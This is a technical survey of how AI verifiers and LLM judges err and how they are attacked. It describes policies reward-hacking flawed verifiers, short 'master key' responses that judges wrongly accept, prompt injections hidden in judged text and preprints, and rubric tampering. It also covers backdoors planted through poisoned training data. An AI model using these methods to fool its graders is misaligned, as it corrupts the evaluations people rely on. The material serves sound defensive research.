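A verifier's average error rate can hide a category of problems on which it is useless. Gupta and Joshi report from Zhou and colleagues' data that verifiers wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and rejected responses that didn't match their own solutions, which were often wrong on hard problems.

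The type of wrong output used to test a verifier also matters. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) tested verifiers that check statements about videos, using false statements that denied an event and false statements close in content to the true one. A verifier chosen for its performance on the mixture of mistakes the generating model made was 7.45 points more accurate on that mixture than one chosen for its performance on denials alone.

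For each category, the report should give the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the coverage, each with a confidence interval. Zhou and colleagues scored an unreadable verdict as half an acceptance instead of counting it separately, which pulls both error rates towards 50%.

Error rates by category also let a team test whether the verifier's errors could change a conclusion. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, estimated these rates from 1,356 human-labelled criteria and three runs of its verifier, then simulated 500 noisier versions of its leaderboard. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 stayed first and second in all 500, and only the third to fifth places changed. The simulation treated errors as independent, so it can't rule out that the verifier systematically favours one model's style.

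### Repeating the test as the system changes

A new model, a new prompt or further training can change the outputs enough to make old error rates obsolete. However, measuring again on only the new outputs can also mislead, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. They studied a verifier that checks only whether a model has boxed its answer to a school mathematics problem, although a successful answer must be both boxed and correct. The verifier's AUC is the probability that it scores a random successful answer above a random failed one, with ties counting half. The AUC fell from 0.92 before training to 0.51 afterwards, which is about the same as guessing.

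The verifier could still tell boxed from unboxed answers almost perfectly, but the failures had changed. If $q$ is the share of failed answers that are boxed, then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)A_{\text{own}} + qA_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is the AUC against unboxed failures and $A_{\text{cross}}$ the AUC against boxed ones. Training raised $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96, because the model had learned to box its answers. The new AUC is 0.04 × 0.995 + 0.96 × 0.489, or about 0.51, and it depends almost entirely on a distinction the verifier was never meant to make.

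Retraining the verifier in response can make it less accurate. In a second task, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained verifiers of hardware limits on fresh outputs, using overall success as the label. In all 40 comparisons, the retrained verifiers were worse at recognising violations. Labelling the hardware limits separately and putting old failures back into the data prevented this. A repeat test should likewise combine a fresh sample with a fixed set of old failures, and label each criterion separately.

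### Searching for errors that a sample misses

If a flaw in a verifier affects one wrong output in 1,000, a random sample of 500 wrong outputs has a 61% chance of missing it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, argues that such errors average out when the verifier ranks outputs produced without access to its scores. When the verifier is used as a training reward or a runtime gate, however, the outputs it scores come from a search for ones it scores wrongly, and one rare flaw can be enough to make it unusable in that role.

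Software testers look for rare flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on many deliberately altered inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to three kinds of deterministic check. For each kind, it compared a version with planted bugs to a stricter version.

| | Mathematics | Tool calls | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Simple arithmetic | Scheduling an event, sending an email or searching, with a request in JSON | Short Python functions, such as reversing a string |
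| Planted bugs | Accepts the first number anywhere in the response; ignores contradictory answers; tolerates nearby values | Checks that the required fields exist but ignores wrong tool names, wrong values and duplicate fields | Runs only the visible tests; accepts printed text in place of a returned value; lacks a time limit |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 83.2% | 86.9% | 55.7% |

The strict versions accepted none of these outputs. Ray also added the fixes one at a time, which shows how much each one helped. In mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut the false positive rate from 83% to 23%, and tightening the numerical tolerance cut it to zero. For tool calls, the most useful fix was checking the values in the fields. For code, reaching zero required checking the returned value and adding hidden tests.

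Ray then had a search program look for wrong answers that the verifier would accept, using only the verifier's rewards. It found one within two queries in 94 of 100 trials in mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and within four queries in every trial. A simple learning algorithm that chose among response templates reached an average reward of 0.97 in mathematics, although only 17% of its responses were correct. Because Ray planted the bugs and wrote the templates, these figures show how quickly feedback leads to an existing flaw, not how often real verifiers fail.

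Tests of existing software were harder to interpret. Math-Verify accepted all ten responses that gave the right value in a sentence without the required final-answer marker, which is an error only under Ray's strict rule. A JSON validator had a false positive rate of zero on 80 wrong tool calls, but this doesn't show that it can detect errors, because it failed to read any of them (zero coverage).

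A tester can also fuzz a learned verifier, although there is no code to repair and usually no strict version to compare it with. The tester can rewrite correct answers using Xin's method, and in ordinary text can make an output wrong by changing a number or deleting a "not". The tester should run each altered output through the verifier several times, because an output that passes every time is more dangerous than one that passes by luck. The tester can then alter the accepted outputs further. When Ray did this with the deterministic checks for mathematics and code, one round raised the share of test cases that only the buggy verifier accepted from about half to all.

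Contradictions provide another test that needs no labels. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite sentences, such as 61 < 72 and 61 > 72 written out in words, of which exactly one is true. A verifier that accepts both sentences in 6 of 100 such pairs has a false positive rate of at least 6% on these pairs. The true rate may be much higher, because the test misses cases where the verifier accepts the false sentence and rejects the true one.

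A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of reliability for a learned verifier than for a program, because nobody can list all the inputs that might affect a learned verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that checks reasoning steps. It withstood a deliberate attack but was still exploited in training.

### Selection error

Error rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects outputs, but many verifiers rank candidates instead. For these, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses selection error, the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two outputs that differ in true quality, with a tie counting as half an error. When quality has only two levels, selection error equals 1 − AUC.

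Suppose two verifiers each score the same six answers to a question from 0 to 10. An answer is acceptable if its true quality on that scale is 5 or more, and a verifier accepts any answer it scores 5 or more.

| Answer | True quality | Verifier P | Verifier Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| F | 0 | 2 | 3 |

P is the better filter. It accepts A, B and C and rejects the rest, so its accuracy is 100%, while Q also accepts D and E, so its accuracy is 67%. But Q is better at selecting among answers. The six answers form 15 pairs. P wrongly prefers C to both A and B, and ties A with B and D with E, so its selection error is (2 + ½ + ½)/15 = 0.20. Q only ties B with C, so its selection error is ½/15, or about 0.03. If the user receives the top-scoring answer, they get C with P and the better answer, A, with Q.

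Both responses in each pair should answer the same question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, largely because some prompts get better responses than others. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and two-thirds of the pairs were tied. Counting each tie as half an error, the selection error was about 0.45. Picking the top-scoring response achieved 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Choosing from a larger set of candidates is harder still. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking out a sound piece of research when it appeared with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it appeared with one.

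Arunkumar and colleagues calculated selection error for verifiers of explanations. A model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program could work out exactly which facts mattered. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation stated the correct decision had a selection error of 0.504, because good and bad explanations both state it. Another, which checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, had a selection error of 0.208 because it gave the top score to explanations that also cited irrelevant facts.

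A model trained against the second of these verifiers learned to pad its explanations, and their true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A language model judge also gave scores that were too high at the start of training, but its selection error was only 0.090 and it did no measurable harm. Selection error predicted the size of the damage poorly. Compared with training on the exact reward, padding lowered true quality by 0.218 in the original setting and by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs of a second implementation.

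### What to report

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a reporting protocol for studies that use verifiers in training. A team that uses a verifier only to grade or filter needs the protocol's items on the verifier, its errors and the reference labels.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Verifier's name, version, extraction settings and coverage | One changed setting can reverse many verdicts |
| Whether it judges criteria together or separately, and its output limit | Both affect accuracy, and a short limit can prevent a verdict |
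| The grader used for the final evaluation | The same method gets different scores from different graders |
| Both error rates, or $J$ and its uncertainty, measured on the policy's outputs when training begins and again when it ends | Error rates change with the policy |
| Whether errors are random or systematic, with false positives and false negatives tested separately | A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one |
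| Adversarial tests of learned verifiers | Ordinary outputs may never reveal an exploitable false positive |
| Rate of invalid responses | Missing verdicts distort both error rates |
| An oracle's reward beside the training reward | The training reward can rise while true quality falls |
| Final and best versions of the policy | The best version alone hides a later collapse |
| Success in $k$ attempts as well as in one | Wrong labels can push success in several attempts below the untrained model's |
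| Several runs, or their variance | With one judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs |
| Evidence of health other than the variety of outputs (entropy) | Varied outputs can still be wrong |
| More than one model family | 44 of 46 training studies used a Qwen model |
| Comparison with random rewards and rewards for format alone | Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points |
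| Benchmarks newer than the model, and a test for memorised questions | That model could complete over half of MATH-500's problems from their first 60% |
| Results by problem and category | In one study, models lost 21.6% of problems while average accuracy held steady or rose |
| Accuracy of rewards, if the model's majority answer replaces the key | In one case 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were |
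| An audit of the reference labels | About 20% of the labels in one widely used dataset are wrong |
| Filtering of any training examples copied from another model, by true reward | Models can inherit exploits from a few bad examples |
| Verdicts and code | Others can then recheck the errors against a better oracle |

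## Inputs that make a learned verifier accept wrong answers

A language model used as a verifier may accept a candidate that contains no answer, such as the single word "Solution" when the answer key is "1/2". A string comparison would always reject this candidate.

A string comparison treats the candidate as data. It compares characters, and no choice of characters changes what the program does next. (Checks that run the candidate, such as test suites, lack this protection, as Rajan's call-stack exploit showed.) A language model receives its instructions, the question, the key and the candidate as one sequence of tokens, and the labels that separate the parts are only more tokens. For a verifier that replies in one word, Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write the verdict as the sign of

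$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}},$$

where $z_{\text{No}}$ and $z_{\text{Yes}}$ are the scores that the model gives to the two possible replies. The verifier accepts when $F$ is negative. Both scores depend on every token in the sequence, so a candidate can pass by matching the key or by containing anything else that favours "Yes".

The judged text is one of four things that an attacker might change.

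| What the attacker changes | Who can change it | Effect on a string comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The text being judged | Anyone whose work the verifier judges, including a policy in training | None, unless the text matches the key |
| The verifier's prompt or rubric | Whoever writes or supplies it | None, as it has no prompt |
| The verifier's training data or weights | Annotators, authors of web pages, publishers of models | None, as it has no training |
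| The reference | Whoever writes the answer key or source document | It accepts whatever the false reference says |

If someone changes the answer key to "1/3", both kinds of verifier will accept "1/3". This risk is greatest for verifiers that look up their own references, since whoever makes a false claim can also publish a web page that supports it.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies and sorts attacks by when they take place. Training-time attacks corrupt the data, labels or rubrics that shape a verifier's judgments, and inference-time attacks manipulate what the trained verifier reads. Most of the attacks it describes use the judged text, which is easier to reach than the data, labels or rubrics.

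### Ten responses with no answer in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the larger Qwen2.5-72B as a judge that rewarded each response after comparing it with a reference answer. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When tested on 5,000 other questions, the trained model answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with a similar opening. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

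Zhao and colleagues call such responses master keys and systematically tested ten of them. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the equivalents of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

They submitted each key as the response to every question in five test sets: 6,000 questions from many subjects (Multi-subject RLVR), 5,000 open-ended questions (NaturalReasoning), 1,319 school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), 5,000 harder mathematics problems (MATH) and 933 problems from the AIME competition. Each judge also received the question and the correct answer. The prompt for general-purpose judges included an instruction to reply "NO" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Since no key contains an answer, every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the percentage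 of responses accepted, averaged over the ten keys. The last column gives the highest rate for any one key on any one test set.

| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
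| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Omni-Judge (trained to verify) | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| general-verifier (trained to verify) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
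| Multi-sub RM (trained to verify) | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

How often a verifier accepts a wrong answer depends heavily on the particular key, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space for 57.7% of the MATH problems and the Spanish word for "solution" for 1.8%. General-verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the AIME problems and a full stop for none.

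A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how often it accepts master keys. On Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, Llama-3-70B judged 92.5% of responses correctly and general-verifier only 67.7%, yet Llama-3-70B accepted master keys eight times as often. Blocking the ten master keys would not help much, because close paraphrases also work. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for half of the GSM8K problems. Retraining helped far more. Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen models, called Master-RM, to reject empty openings, and these models accepted only 0.1% and 0.8% of the keys.

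### Larger models and reasoning prompts

Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest master keys, but its verdicts agreed so little with human ones (kappa of 0.10) that it was useless as a judge. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

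Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. They sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this. To test this explanation, they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH.

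That supports the hypothesis for mathematics, but the hypothesis can't be the whole explanation. On NaturalReasoning, the same change only lowered the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge that accepts whenever it can solve the question should also accept more master keys on easy questions than on hard ones, but Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 4.7% on school arithmetic and 28.2% on AIME.

Zhao and colleagues also asked four of the judges to reason step by step, and took the majority of five verdicts. Averaged over the five test sets, this lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted master keys from 66.8% to 50.9%, that of Llama-3-70B from 80.6% to about 69%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 76.9% to about 42%. But it raised the rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%, and on GSM8K it made three of the four judges worse. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B accepted master keys for 95.5% of GSM8K problems, 81.0%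 of MATH problems and 38.1% of AIME problems. This pattern is expected if the judge solves the problem, finds that its own answer matches the reference answer, and doesn't check the response.

### Thirteen kinds of false answer

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested smaller verifiers on a wider range of responses in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, another version of their study of what rules miss. They wrote 13 kinds of false answer. Some have no content, such as a stray bracket or 1,000 random characters. Others assert that the answer is correct, either in one word, repeatedly, or with a claim to have checked it. The rest imitate the verifier's output or its instructions, sometimes disguised by markup, unusual characters or another language. For each of about 471 mathematics problems, they gave ten verifiers the true answer and a randomly chosen false answer of each kind.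 The table shows the percentage accepted for five kinds and the average for all 13.

| Verifier | Claims to have checked | Claims authority | Stray symbols | Random text | States the verdict | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5 | 7.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 11.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 77.9 | 20.8 | 44.4 | 5.5 | 22.7 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 25.5 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.8 | 5.3 | 12.3 |
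| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.6 | 30.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.9 | 1.5 | 22.7 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (trained to verify) | 27.6 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| general-verifier (trained to verify) | 28.5 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 18.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| xVerify-0.5B (trained to verify) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
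| xVerify-3B (trained to verify) | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Claims to have checked the answer were the most effective, averaging 29% over the ten verifiers. Direct commands to ignore the instructions averaged 11%. A filter that detects only commands would therefore miss the most effective responses.

Gupta and Joshi cite the table's highest rate, 77.9%, for all generative verifiers, including those with special training, but it comes from a general mathematics model. The highest rate among the verifiers trained for the task is 35.0%, for R1-Distill-Verifier, which Huang and colleagues trained themselves. Training made it more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it started from, but also raised its average acceptance of false answers from 12.3% to 18.8%.

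### Is written reasoning the weak point?

The two xVerify models output a verdict directly, while the other eight write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues conclude that generative verifiers tend to be more vulnerable, especially to text that disrupts their reasoning.

In one example, the correct answer to a sum was 0.3, and the policy answered with only an opening bracket, "{". R1-Distill-Verifier took 0.3 from the answer key and wrote that the policy's answer was the set {0.3}. It then explained that a set with one element is equivalent to that element, and accepted the answer. A generative verifier bases its verdict partly on the text it has already written, so misstating the policy's answer made it easy to justify accepting it. A verifier that gives its verdict immediately writes no intermediate text that could introduce this kind of error.

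However, xVerify also differs from the other verifiers in its training data. Zhao and colleagues tested verifiers of all four types, which helps separate the two explanations. The table groups the verifiers' average acceptance rates for the ten master keys.

| | Verdict only | Writes before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained to verify** | 0.1% to 1.1% (two Master-RMs, Multi-sub RM) | 9.7% and 14.3% (general-verifier, Omni-Judge) |
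| **General-purpose** | 12.6% to 80.6% (two Qwen2.5 and two Llama 3 models) | 40.4% to about 69% (the same four, with five votes) |

Answering without reasoning first did little to protect the general-purpose models. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of the master keys this way. Specially trained verifiers that gave only a verdict had the lowest acceptance rates, and those that reasoned first did worse. But this comparison covers only five models trained on different data, and the Master-RMs had seen similar attacks in training. Among the general-purpose judges, OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it replies, had the lowest average acceptance rate. Reasoning thus gives an attack another way to succeed, but a capable model may also use it to notice that the response is empty.

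### Newer judges and stronger attacks

Li and colleagues tried the same ten master keys on newer open models and measured the share of questions on which the model falsely accepted at least one key. Depending on the test set, that share was between 79% and 98% for Qwen3-30B, between 33% and 99% for Llama-3.3-70B, and between 42% and 92% for Gemma-3-4B. These figures can't be compared with the averages of Zhao and colleagues, because if each of ten keys worked on 10% of questions, independently of the others, at least one would work on 65%.

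The two studies also contradict each other on general-verifier. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of AIME problems, but Li and colleagues report that none of the ten keys worked on it for any AIME problem. The difference may arise because Li and colleagues take each verdict from the first token of the reply. That method suits a judge that replies in one word, but general-verifier normally reasons first.

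Li and colleagues then ran an automated search for more short responses that each judge would wrongly accept, limited to text that a policy might plausibly produce. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and test set, more than 90% of questions had at least one response that worked. But the collections are large, with 936 responses for Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, and a typical response worked on 30% of questions.

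In all these tests the attack replaces the whole response. When Li and colleagues instead added the same text to the end of a wrong solution, it worked 58.1% of the time on Omni-Judge, 27.5% on Llama-3.2-3B, at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges, and never on Master-RM. These lower rates better indicate what happens when someone submits real but mistaken work with a misleading ending. The higher rates from replacing the whole response matter for training, because a policy can omit the solution entirely.

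The causes differ between judges. When Li and colleagues removed every response that contained special symbols, role labels or words such as "answer", the rate on Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Omni-Judge was reacting mainly to formatting, which a program can strip out. On Qwen3-30B the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words worked too. One everyday word, submitted alone, made this judge accept between 50% and 87% of the responses it should have rejected. It also accepted at least 99.9% of correct responses, so a test for false negatives would not have revealed the problem.

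None of these tests covers a frontier model of 2026. Such a model may well reject an answer that is only a colon, but only a test can show that, and the master keys are easy enough to include in any evaluation.

### Instructions hidden in the judged text

An author can also put instructions to the verifier in the text it will judge, which security researchers call prompt injection. In a document, the instructions can be invisible to people, for example as white text on a white page, but still reach the model when a program extracts the text.

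In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, by authors at 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions telling AI systems to review the paper favourably. One author defended the practice as a way to counter reviewers who use AI where conferences forbid it. The report does not show that any of the papers received a better review.

Experiments show that such instructions often work. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several types of injection on five judges and four tasks. The most successful type, which a program had optimised, reached a success rate of 73.8%. Against Llama-3.2-3B, a plain instruction to override the verdict worked about as well (60.1%) as the optimised injection (58.2%). Injections developed on one open model also worked on other open models in 50.5% to 62.6% of cases. Al Masoud and colleagues, who review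 the same experiments, report average success rates of 50% to 68% against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Attackers who could alter the system prompt had success rates 15 percentage points higher on average than those who could only write the judged text.

A committee of models is harder to attack than a single model. In the same tests, a vote among seven different models reduced the optimised injection's success rate to 19.3%. Voting barely reduced ordinary errors in Kohli's panel, but an injection tuned to one model fails on another about half the time. An attacker who tunes the injection against the whole committee might do better.

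Al Masoud and colleagues also describe JudgeDeceiver, an attack on judges that choose the best of several responses. The attacker controls one response and can't see the others. Judges built on four open models chose the attacker's response in 89% to 99% of cases, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten injection. Text optimised on the small model Llama-3-8B also worked 79% of the time on GPT-4. An attacker who can only submit text to a commercial judge can therefore prepare the attack on a free model.

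Judges are still harder to fool with a short, reusable phrase when they choose between responses than when they score them. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, phrases of only four words, added to any text, pushed the scores of several judges to the maximum, but they worked less well when judges compared two texts. To win a comparison, the same phrase has to make the judge prefer whichever text contains it, whether that text comes first or second, which is harder than always raising a score. JudgeDeceiver overcomes this difficulty by optimising for every position.

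Li and colleagues point out that such optimised attacks often produce text so improbable that a policy would never write it during training. These attacks are therefore mainly a threat from outsiders. Master keys, however, are probable text, so both a person and a policy can produce them.

Defences in commercial products can also fail. Al Masoud and colleagues report a test of PAI-Judge, Alibaba's judging service. Its defences stopped the standard attacks, but a combination of two attack methods raised the average scores it gave from about 1.5 to more than 6.

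### Prompt templates and rubrics

Developers can unintentionally weaken a verifier through the prompt they write for it. RobustJudge, one of the studies that Al Masoud and colleagues review, tried 15 attacks on 12 models with different prompt templates. The choice of template alone changed a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The effect can be larger for master keys. Removing the question from the prompt lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted them on GSM8K by almost 88 points. A measured attack rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model and template.

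RobustJudge also found that attacks worked better on judges of translations and other texts than on judges of mathematics and logic. A judge can mistake good wording for a good translation more easily than for a correct mathematical answer, which has to match a definite result. But the master keys can fool even a judge that has a reference answer.

An attacker who writes the judge's prompt can do more damage, and the damage is hard to detect. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack that changes only the wording of a rubric. With the edited rubrics, the judge's agreement with people stayed at about 0.85 on the validation benchmark, but its accuracy on the attacker's target tasks fell by up to 9.5% for judgments of helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. The same rubrics also misled other judge models, and independent evaluators rated them as better written than the originals. Models trained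 on the resulting judgments picked up the bias. A team that validates a rubric on one set of tasks and then uses it on another would not notice the problem.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can reach a verifier's training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the finished model favour any text that contains a certain trigger. The trigger may be a rare word, a writing style or a type of sentence. BadJudge, the first formal study of such backdoors in language-model judges, compares three levels of access. Al Masoud and colleagues summarise its results:

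- An attacker who only publishes text containing the trigger, and hopes that the verifier's developers will collect it, raised the scores of their own model by 20%.
- An attacker who also works as an annotator can give that text high ratings.
- An attacker who trains the verifier and distributes the poisoned weights raised their model's score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5.

Poisoning 1% of the training examples was enough to triple the score of the attacker's model. A poisoned safety filter classified more than 80% of toxic texts as safe. A backdoored model that ranked documents for retrieval put the attacker's document first 96.9% of the time. A citation verifier that relied on this ranking would check claims against the attacker's document, so it could approve a false claim even if it compared the two correctly.

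A backdoor is also hard to find by testing. Suppose the verifier in the running example accepts 20% of ordinary wrong outputs and every wrong output that contains the trigger. If the test sample doesn't contain the trigger, the measured false positive rate will be 20% with or without the backdoor. Rewriting outputs at random, as in fuzzing, is unlikely to produce a rare trigger word that only the attacker knows. Anyone can read a string comparison program and see that it has no backdoor, but nobody can yet inspect a language model's weights with the same certainty. Teams that use a downloaded verifier therefore have to trust its publisher and everyone who supplied the publisher's data.

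## Putting numerical bounds on a verifier's errors

Suppose a verifier rejects all 300 answers that people have labeled wrong. Its false positive rate may still be above zero, because a verifier that accepts one wrong answer in 200 on average has a 22% chance of rejecting all 300.

### How many labels a limit requires

If the false positive rate is $f$, the chance of finding no false positives among $n$ independent wrong answers is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

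$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A limit of 1% therefore requires about 300 wrong answers, and a limit of 0.1% about 3,000, if the verifier accepts none of them. If it accepts some, an exact binomial calculation (the Clopper–Pearson method) gives the number needed. A limit of 1% requires 473 wrong answers with one false positive, 628 with two and 773 with three. The tester should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding labels until the limit drops below 1% will sometimes succeed by luck.

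Only wrong answers count towards these totals. If 90% of a model's outputs are correct, people have to label about 3,000 outputs to find 300 wrong ones. The answers must also be independent, so 300 wrong answers to the same ten questions are weaker evidence than one wrong answer to each of 300 questions.

Even an FPR of 1% can be too high when correct answers are rare. With a TPR of 90%, precision is only 48% if one candidate in a hundred is correct.

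### Correcting a measured pass rate

When a verifier scores a benchmark, the share of answers it accepts, $a$, includes some wrong answers and leaves out some correct ones. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, then on average $a = \text{FPR} + J p$. Solving for $p$ gives the corrected rate:

$$p = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

In the running example, a measured 50% becomes (0.5 − 0.2)/0.7, or 43%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. In this example, the two kinds of error cancel out only at a true accuracy of 67%, so the uncorrected score is too high for models below that level and too low for models above it.

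Dividing by $J$ also magnifies the random error. With 1,000 verdicts, the 95% margin of error is ±3.1 points on the measured 50% and ±3.1/0.7 = ±4.4 points on the corrected 43%.

That assumes that the tester knows the error rates exactly. In practice, the tester estimates them from $m_0$ wrong and $m_1$ correct labelled outputs, and Lee and colleagues add this uncertainty to that of the $n$ verdicts:

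$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat p^{\,2}\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right].$$

With 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the margin grows to ±8.6 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 34% to 51%. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would leave a margin of ±7.3 points, because more verdicts don't improve the estimates of the error rates. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labels between correct and wrong outputs. Applying it here gives 83 correct and 117 wrong outputs, which reduces the ±7.3-point margin to ±7.1.

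If people instead label 200 random outputs and count the correct ones, without using the verifier, the margin is slightly smaller, at ±6.9 points. According to Lee and colleagues, a verifier with equal error rates in both directions needs a $J$ of at least 0.71 before the correction can beat labels alone, and even then only for a model with an accuracy near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

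The correction saves more work if one set of labels can serve many models, but this requires the verifier to have the same error rates on all of them. Those rates can differ widely. Zhou and colleagues' verifier accepted 32% of one model's wrong solutions and 83% of another's. Even a small difference can distort the estimate. If the verifier in the running example has an FPR of 0.3 on a new model instead of 0.2, the correction gives an accuracy of 51% when the true accuracy is 43%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends estimating the difference in $J$ between two models, with a confidence interval, before using the same labels for both. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

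### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

When the labels come from the outputs of the model under test, prediction-powered inference makes better use of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. It takes the average verdict on a large set of outputs and adds the average difference between label and verdict on a small labelled set:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - v_j),$$

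where a verdict $v$ or a human label $y$ is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of a large set. Among 200 random outputs that people also label, the verifier accepts 100 and people accept 86. The difference is −7 points, so the estimate is 43%.

If the verdicts are only weakly correlated with the labels, adding them at full weight only adds noise. A refined version gives them a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. The table compares the methods for the running example, with 200 labels and unlimited verdicts.

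| Method | 95% margin around 43% |
|---|---|
| Corrected pass rate, from 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs | ±7.3 points |
| Labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight (0.69) | ±4.9 points |

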